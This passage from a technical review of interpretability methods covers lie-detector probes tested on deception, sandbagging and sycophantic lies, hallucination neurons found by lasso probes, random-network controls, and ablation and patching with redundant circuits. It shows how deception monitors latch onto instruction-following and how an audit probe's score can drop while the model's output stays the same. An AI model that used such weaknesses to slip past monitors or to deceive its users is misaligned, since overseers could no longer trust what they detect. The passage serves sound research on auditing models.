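Yoo and Skapars had another language model describe the responses at the two ends of each component to see what it captured. Several of the components that transferred distinguished denying or deflecting from giving details, or picked up hedged and defensive wording. Many components with large weights reflected narrower patterns in the training data, such as an explicit "No" or a forceful style. The language model also rated how widely each component was likely to apply. A probe that used only the 19 best-rated components scored 0.88 on the trader's reports but 0.66 on sandbagging.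 Choosing components this way required no examples from the new situations, so an auditor could do it before a new kind of deception appears. The researchers didn't remove any component from the running model, so their results show which directions carry information about deception in several settings but don't show which ones produce it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly what such probes had learned instead of truth. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it suits the character. Because the instructions differ between true and false answers, a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore also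 placed both answers after the same character's instructions.

They added three tests that reverse a correlation common in training data. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the instructions describe a character who privately believes something false. In the third, the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, if the model must answer in square brackets, the correct sum appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]". The table shows the new probe and four of the eight older ones, tested on Llama-3.3-70B. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

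| Training data | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple true and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
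| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four older probes score well in the first column but below chance on compliance. They had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. Answers that do are usually also true, because developers train models to be truthful.

The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data, which include questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer. The researchers inserted both the right and the wrong answer and labelled them by truth, so that following instructions no longer correlated with being truthful. Chemists do the same when they mix samples in which the analyte and an interferent vary independently. The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because the training data included similar conflicts, but they did not include the characters' answers. Other correlations probably remain. On a different model,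 Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three added tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instructions.

A single probe may not be the best way to detect all kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved the score by only 0.03, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.11. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance.

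Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of lie in the study worked well on all of them. So a general direction exists in the activations, but the result doesn't show that this direction would detect a kind of lie missing from the training data.

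The general direction also wasn't the best one for changing behaviour. Ying and colleagues added various truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured its preference for correct answers on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong one's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones with no causal role of its own. But they steered with probe weights, which are filters. The general filter may subtract distractors that the network also uses, so adding it could weaken the preference for correct answers even if the network relies on a general representation of truth.

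## Are the neurons picked out by sparse probes unique?

The deception probes in the previous section could use every activation in a layer, whereas a sparse probe uses only a few neurons and gives the rest a weight of zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probes to look for neurons that respond to a single concept, and other studies have reported small sets of neurons for particular skills, safe behaviour and factual recall. A short list is attractive to an auditor, who could monitor those neurons or switch them off. But even if a short list predicts well, many others might predict equally well.

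### How the lasso chooses between near-copies

Sparse probes often rely on the lasso penalty. For a linear model, the lasso minimises

½ × mean squared error + α(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so a very small weight costs almost nothing and there is little to gain by removing it. With the lasso, each unit of weight costs the same however small the weight is, and an input stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than that.

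If two inputs are exact copies, the lasso has no preference between weights of 1 and 0 and weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs cost the same. If they are near-copies, a tiny difference can decide. Let ρ be the correlation between two standardised inputs, and let g₁ and g₂ be their covariances with the target. When only the first input is in the model, its weight is g₁ − α. The second input's covariance with the remaining error is then g₂ − ρ(g₁ − α), and the lasso leaves it out if this is no larger than α. Rearranging gives

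g₁ − g₂ ≥ (g₁ − α)(1 − ρ)

In the earlier example, both true weights are 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariances would have to differ by about 0.33 before the lasso dropped an input. At 0.99, a difference of 0.009 is enough. With 100 samples and a noise variance of one, chance alone typically makes the covariances differ by about 0.014 at that correlation. This is why the lasso drops one of the inputs in about half of data sets, and it is equally likely to drop either one.

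With more data the choice becomes consistent, but the lasso may simply keep the slightly less noisy of two near-copies every time.

In a wheat spectrum, the protein band from 2050 to 2180 nanometres contains 66 readings. The lasso might keep only the one at 2112. A chemist can see the whole peak in the spectrum, so they wouldn't conclude that protein absorbs at 2112 nanometres but not at 2110. Neurons have no natural order like wavelengths do, so a reader who sees one selected neuron can't tell whether it is the only one carrying that information or one of fifty.

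In 2005 the statisticians Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso so that correlated inputs tend to enter the model together.

### The search for hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible answer that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination in six language models. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

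contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the layer's output vector

Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to distinguish false answers from true ones and from the words around the answer. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, a probe on these neurons identified hallucinations on trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons.

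The selected neurons therefore carry more information about hallucination than typical neurons, but other neurons may carry just as much. To find out, a researcher could remove the selected neurons, repeat the search on the rest and see whether the new selection predicts hallucination as accurately as the first.

Gao and colleagues used the lasso because they assumed that a small subset of neurons drives hallucination. The short list it returned isn't evidence for that assumption, because the lasso could also have returned a short list if thousands of neurons carried nearly the same information.

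Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a general tendency to satisfy the user's request.

### Five diagnostics

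Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, which gives the probe 348,160 inputs. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches), and kept only those that the model answered correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times.

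The table uses the same ranking score as the deception probes, with 0.5 as chance.

| Model | Questions | Neurons selected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 |

Cavus and colleagues report larger gains than the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they define gain as the score minus 0.5, while the original defines it as the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. It is fairer to compare the accuracy of a probe trained on TriviaQA. In the new study, this was 71% on TriviaQA (77% in the original), 78% on BioASQ (71%) and 65% on NQ-Open (71%). The new study therefore replicates the original finding that a few neurons can predict hallucination, with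 roughly similar accuracy.

To test whether the selected neurons are special, Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics:

1. For each selected neuron, find the most strongly correlated neuron outside the selection. It is a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative.
2. Repeat the selection on at least five resampled versions of the data. For each pair of selections, divide the number of neurons in both by the number in either. An average below 0.7 is a warning sign.
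3. Refit the probe with a ridge penalty, which gives a dense model, and take as many of its top-ranked neurons as the lasso selected. It is a warning sign if fewer than half of the lasso's neurons are among them.
4. Scale the selected neurons up and down in the running model, and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other data sets and models. An overlap near zero is a warning sign.

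Gemma 3 4B showed the first three warning signs on all three collections. (The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons.)

| Diagnostic | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected neurons with a partner above 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between sparse and dense rankings | 10% | 25% | 0% |

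Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a partner with a correlation above 0.7. That threshold is lenient, because two neurons correlated at 0.7 are far from interchangeable: one accounts for only 49% of the other's variance. At 0.973, the highest correlation in the study, it accounts for 95%. The count would also be easier to interpret next to the same figure for random neurons, because if most neurons have a close partner, the result reflects the network more than how the neurons were selected.

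An overlap of 0.47 between two selections of ten means they share six or seven neurons. Two random selections from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any, so the search finds something repeatable. But all the resamples come from the same questions, and new questions would probably produce less agreement. The study used only five resamples, which give ten pairs to compare. BioASQ missed the threshold by just 0.01, and Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as practical guidelines without a theoretical basis.

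We'd expect collinearity to cause low agreement between the sparse and dense rankings. Suppose ten near-identical neurons should have a combined weight of 1, and a neuron unlike any other should have a weight of 0.3. Ridge gives each of the ten about 0.1, so the lone neuron ranks first. The lasso may give nearly the whole weight to one of the ten, which then ranks first. The top neuron differs between the two methods even though both give the group about the same total weight.

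The results across data sets are the best evidence that a probe could use other neurons instead. On Gemma 3 4B, the selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, higher than the 0.702 it scored on NQ-Open in that run. Neurons outside the BioASQ selection must therefore also carry information about biomedical hallucinations. The probe trained on BioASQ scored 0.969 on BioASQ but only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open, so its neurons may partly reflect something particular to biomedical questions.

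The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections did share four neurons, and neuron 4146 in layer 16 also appeared in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues calculate that such overlaps would be extremely unlikely if the selections were random. This is a weak test, because the expected overlap between random selections is so close to zero that even one shared neuron is significant at p = 0.0001. Cavus and colleagues treat the recurring neurons as candidates for further experiments and acknowledge that each may only represent a group of correlated neurons.

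### Suppressing the selected neurons

For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them while the model answered 500 questions, using five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
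| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but suppressing random neurons also lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the 0.9-point drop from suppressing the selected ones.

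Cavus and colleagues report that the effects are statistically significant and larger than those of random neurons. Their significance test, McNemar's, compares the number of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. They used it only to compare the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the unchanged model. The test therefore shows that suppressing these neurons changed the answers, but not that it changed them more than suppressing other neurons would. To show that, they would need to suppress many random sets of neurons and count how often the effect is as large as that of the selected neurons. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of neurons linked to invented references, partly addresses this by repeating its random control in five trials.

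If these neurons caused hallucinations, we might expect accuracy to rise when they are removed, but it fell. One possible reason is that a less compliant model refuses more often, and the study counts refusals as incorrect. Another is that removing the neurons damages the model in general. Cavus and colleagues did not test for general damage and call such a test the most important follow-up.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found an even smaller effect. When hallucination neurons were set to zero in three models, using 200 new questions for each subject area, the hallucination rate within the same area rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance (p = 0.316). The paper concludes that the neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but too few to control it, perhaps because the tendency is spread across many neurons that can replace one another. This null result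 doesn't prove that the neurons play no part, since others may compensate when they are set to zero.

### What methods find in random networks

Diagnostics for correlated neurons don't test whether a finding is related to what the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

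*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It collects studies in which explanation methods gave plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some maps of important pixels still looked convincing after researchers randomized the weights. Probes recovered grammatical information, and sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful. Even methods based on interventions found apparent mechanisms.

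In one demonstration, researchers ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

Unlike the dead salmon, which carried no information about the photographs, a random network does carry information about its input, because different words produce different activations. A probe can learn which activations go with words such as "awful" and use them to recognise a negative review. The probe's result is genuine, but it isn't due to anything the network learned.

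The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues tried this with 20 random versions of BERT. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. In a third test, on a small Pythia model, they kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors that represent words) and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some information about where places are, and the final layers of the trained model contained more of it than the final layers of the randomised one.

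With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A trained layer can therefore be significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, and no layer could remain significant after a standard correction for testing all 12 layers of BERT. That no result was significant for sentiment is weak evidence that training added nothing, especially because the advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

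The planted noise variables that chemists use are a similar control, but they contain no information about the analyte, so a wavelength that beats them probably carries some signal. Activations in a random network do contain information about the text, so a trained network that beats them has probably made the concept easier to read. Neither control tests uniqueness. If fifty neurons carry nearly the same learned signal, all fifty can pass, just as all the wavelengths in a protein band can outscore artificial noise.

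Researchers could adapt the control to hallucination neurons by feeding the trained model's questions and answers through a random network. If a probe on the random network also predicted which answers were false, the wording alone would identify many of them, perhaps because models tend to fail on obscure topics. The selected neurons might then be responding to the topic.

Méloux and colleagues consider passing a random-network test "a very low bar". They see the deeper problem as being that several explanations often fit the same network equally well. In their view, an explanation is a statistical estimate, so researchers should state in advance what they want to predict about the network, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the smallest error. Researchers should also report their uncertainty,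 for example by giving all the explanations compatible with the data.

For sparse probes, this would mean reporting a Rashomon set of neuron lists instead of the one list that the lasso returns. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 would appear as alternatives. This would prevent readers from mistaking one of many possible lists for a discovery about particular neurons, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, and Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative.

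### Would single-purpose neurons be unique?

Many researchers have doubted that single neurons are worth studying, because some respond to several things that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this is mostly a misunderstanding. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

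Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents these figures as rough and dependent on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. A news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch.

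Later work supports parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one role or one dominant role, though some have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

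Even if every neuron represented only one feature, a neuron selected by a sparse probe need not be unique, because many neurons can represent the same feature. If a layer's 10,000 neurons were divided equally among 500 features, each feature would have 20 neurons, and a sparse probe might keep one of them and drop the other 19. Chemists see the same redundancy in isolated absorption bands, where every wavelength may respond to the same substance and no other.

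Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active neurons a model must keep for each word or word fragment to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts show that many neurons act at once, but they don't show how many of them have the same function.

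A neuron may also have a single function that differs from the concept the probe was trained to detect. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. A sparse probe for religious content might select this neuron if the training questions often mentioned John. Similarly, a neuron that predicts hallucination might function as a detector of obscure names.

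Single-purpose neurons would still make sparse probes more useful. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a language model could use to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. With descriptions this good, an auditor could look up what a selected neuron does, search for others with the same function and test them as a group. The search would miss neurons that carry the same information for a different reason, as a water band does in a model that predicts sugar.

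## Can interventions identify the parts that matter when parts back each other up?

An auditor who has found a group of candidate neurons can change their activations and run the network again on the same text. Chemists can't do this, and the closest they can come is to prepare designed mixtures. Sharkey and colleagues note that biological systems don't allow this much access and control either. But changing one part of the network may have no visible effect if another part can do the same job, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that the changed part doesn't matter.

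### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching instead replaces it with the value it takes on another input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate patching with a neuron that might help a language model choose between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The teachers" and record the neuron's activation.
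2. Run it on "The teacher" and record a score, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but replace the neuron's activation with the value from step 1 and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

A large difference means that the neuron strongly influences the choice of verb for this pair of inputs.

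Researchers can patch in two directions, which can give very different results. In noising, they run the model on a normal input but give one part the value it has on an altered input. In denoising, they run the model on the altered input but restore one part to its normal value.

### Two parts that do the same job

The earlier example of a network that returns the larger of two equal inputs applies to its internal parts too. If the output is max(a, b) and both parts equal 1, an auditor who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the output to 0. (The weak effect of suppressing hallucination neurons may be another example.)

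If the output is min(a, b), the network needs both parts. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2.

| Test | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | (a + b)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one part | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restore one part after removing both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

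*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. It proves that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and that denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses both noising and denoising to distinguish the three gates.

With two parts, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows. It gives redundant parts some credit, and the credits add up to the joint effect. But the value is the same in all three columns, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether removing one part is enough to switch off a behaviour, as it is for min(a, b) but not for max(a, b).

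Testing every group of parts soon takes too many runs. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ groups, or 4,096 for 12 parts. The small version of the language model GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, units that move information between words, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Testing only pairs takes 10,296 runs per input, but it misses any three parts that can replace one another, because removing two of them changes nothing. Analysts can estimate Shapley values by adding the heads in random order, which takes 145 runs per order, but the estimates don't show which heads can replace one another.

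Researchers can test every combination of parts when there are only a few. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 attention heads on a standard task, in which the model must complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name, Anna. Three of the heads had almost no effect alone but contributed in pairs.

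Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general relation between the two directions of patching:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network. For either part of max(a, b), the equation is 0 = 1 − 1, and for min(a, b) it is 1 = 0 + 1. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, and it tends to be small when the two inputs are similar. On a verb-agreement task where the inputs differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.15 on the name task in a larger GPT-2 model, and 0.10 on a year-comparison task in an even larger one. Rankings from noising or denoising alone are therefore unreliable when the inputs differ a lot.

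### Backup behaviour in language models

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and others introduced the name task in 2022. They found heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, and other heads that take over when the first group is ablated. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer of a language model can make another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so might encourage backups.

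*Copy Suppression*, also from 2023, distinguished backup heads, which add more support for the right name after an ablation, from heads that normally reduce support for the word the model is about to produce, and reduce it less once that support has weakened. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reported that several models compensate for the ablation of many of their heads, though usually incompletely.

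The newest measurements suggest that compensation depends on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in six Pythia models. They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, where a logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. In each model, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 logits to this difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss remained.

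In a second experiment, they removed about 0.8 logits and held selected heads at their normal outputs so those heads couldn't respond. The table shows the drop in the logit difference for three of the models.

| Model | Contribution removed | Drop, all heads free to respond | Drop, backup heads held fixed | Drop, backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
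| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would make the retrieval heads look slightly harmful. With both kinds of response blocked, ablating the heads lowers the output by nearly their full contribution. The largest model also has backups, since holding them fixed increased the drop by 0.30 logits, although the remaining attention heads' responses added up to only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some responses may cancel others, but haven't tested this. Holding heads fixed is a useful check if the auditor already knows which heads respond.

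A part can seem to have a backup even when no other part carries the same information. Suppose a later part always subtracts half of a, so that the output is a − ½a. Removing a then lowers the output by only half of a's direct contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' values in steps from those for a true statement to those for a matching false one, and the other way round.

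If a backup switches on when a signal is lost, its contribution should change suddenly at some step. But for 68 of 81 later parts, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the change in the neurons, and 52 of those parts worked against the neurons. This is good evidence against sudden switching in this task. It doesn't rule out spare copies elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose parts whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

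### Activations outside their normal range

Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value and −1 is its value for the opposite statement:

dose = 2 × (new value − midpoint) / (normal value − opposite value)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of 2 × (0 − 2.5)/1 = −5, which puts it five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. A researcher who does this to remove the signal instead pushes the neuron to a value that may never otherwise occur.

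Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that setting neurons to zero can make them seem to hold knowledge that they may not have. A small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. These activations were typically around 2.5 in size and differed by only about 0.12 between questions, so the model depended on a nearly constant signal that carried little or no information about the particular city.

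Patching avoids extreme values but, like marginal Shapley values, can still create combinations that never occur in normal use. The choice between patching and ablation also affects the results. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), the effects measured by the two methods differed by 0.22 to 0.85 across five circuits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The effect of a disturbance's size can also be mistaken for the effect of its content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The model's compensation depended on the content of the disturbance, not its size.

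### Averages that hide opposite effects

If a neuron raises the score by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is zero. An auditor who looks only at the average will treat it like a neuron that does nothing.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives two examples from language models. In one, a feature seemed important for the name task as a whole but was active only when the names came in one of their two possible orders. In the other, steering a model towards an answer worked smoothly on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the questions. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Plotting each input's effect would also show whether the inputs fall into separate groups.

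### When gender perfectly predicts profession

Interventions can also help when the training data can't separate two signals. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly, so no statistical method could determine from the labels which of the two the researchers wanted the classifiers to learn.

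They built the classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used sparse autoencoders to describe the activations as features. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output and selected the most influential ones, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and, in a further step, retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

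The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, for Pythia and then for Gemma. In the "gender" column, 50% means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% / 67.7% | 87.4% / 81.9% | 24.4% / 18.2% |
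| Random features removed | 61.8% / 67.3% | 87.5% / 82.3% | 24.4% / 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% / 76.0% | 54.0% / 51.5% | 76.0% / 50.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% / 95.0% | 52.0% / 52.4% | 89.0% / 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 95.0% | 49.4% / 50.6% | 91.9% / 93.1% |

The retrained classifiers did about as well as those trained on balanced data. Retraining is also a demanding test for hidden backups, because the biased data would have rewarded the classifier for using any gender signal that was still easy to read.

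Human judgement about named features provided information that the training data lacked, much as a chemist's knowledge of absorption bands can. The method depends on people being able to understand the features. Marks and colleagues abandoned the same procedure for single neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Gender is also easy to recognise in a biography, and sorting features would be harder if the unwanted signal were unfamiliar. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

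### Features that drive a probe and features that drive the output

An accurate probe may read activations that have little effect on what a model writes. Palit, Draye and colleagues tested this in two small language models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026). They replaced some of each network's computations with a sparse model whose features are easier to follow. For each text, they traced backwards to find which features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's next word. They then ablated the features found only by the first search, only by the second, or by both.

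The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with probes for toxicity and truthfulness.

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only those driving the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only those driving the output | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those driving both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

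For toxicity, ablating the features behind the probe would lower its score by more than half without changing the model's next word. An audit that relied on the probe's score could therefore report an improvement even though the model's immediate response had not changed.

Truthfulness separates less well, since the features that matter most to the probe also affect the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the features specific to the truthfulness probe barely changed the probe's score. Part of the result follows from the design, because the probe-only group excludes every feature that the tracing method linked to the next word. The experiment would also miss a concept that affects a later sentence but not the next word.

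### Can different circuits pass the same tests?

Researchers often summarise the results of their interventions as a circuit, a set of parts and connections they consider responsible for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it takes activations from an altered input. According to the review, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because many behaviours depend on redundant pathways.

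Even a circuit that passes may not be the only one that does. Some alternatives are trivial, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output gives a new, equally faithful circuit. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and others that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. That work found that several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

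Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections for different small circuits that could still do the name task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. The resulting two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. Twenty searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, produced circuits that averaged 99.95% accuracy but shared only 20 connections.

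Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains many mechanisms side by side, but their results support only a weaker claim, because a small circuit that can perform the task isn't necessarily how the model performs it. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. A search over so many combinations may also find circuits that work in isolation but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

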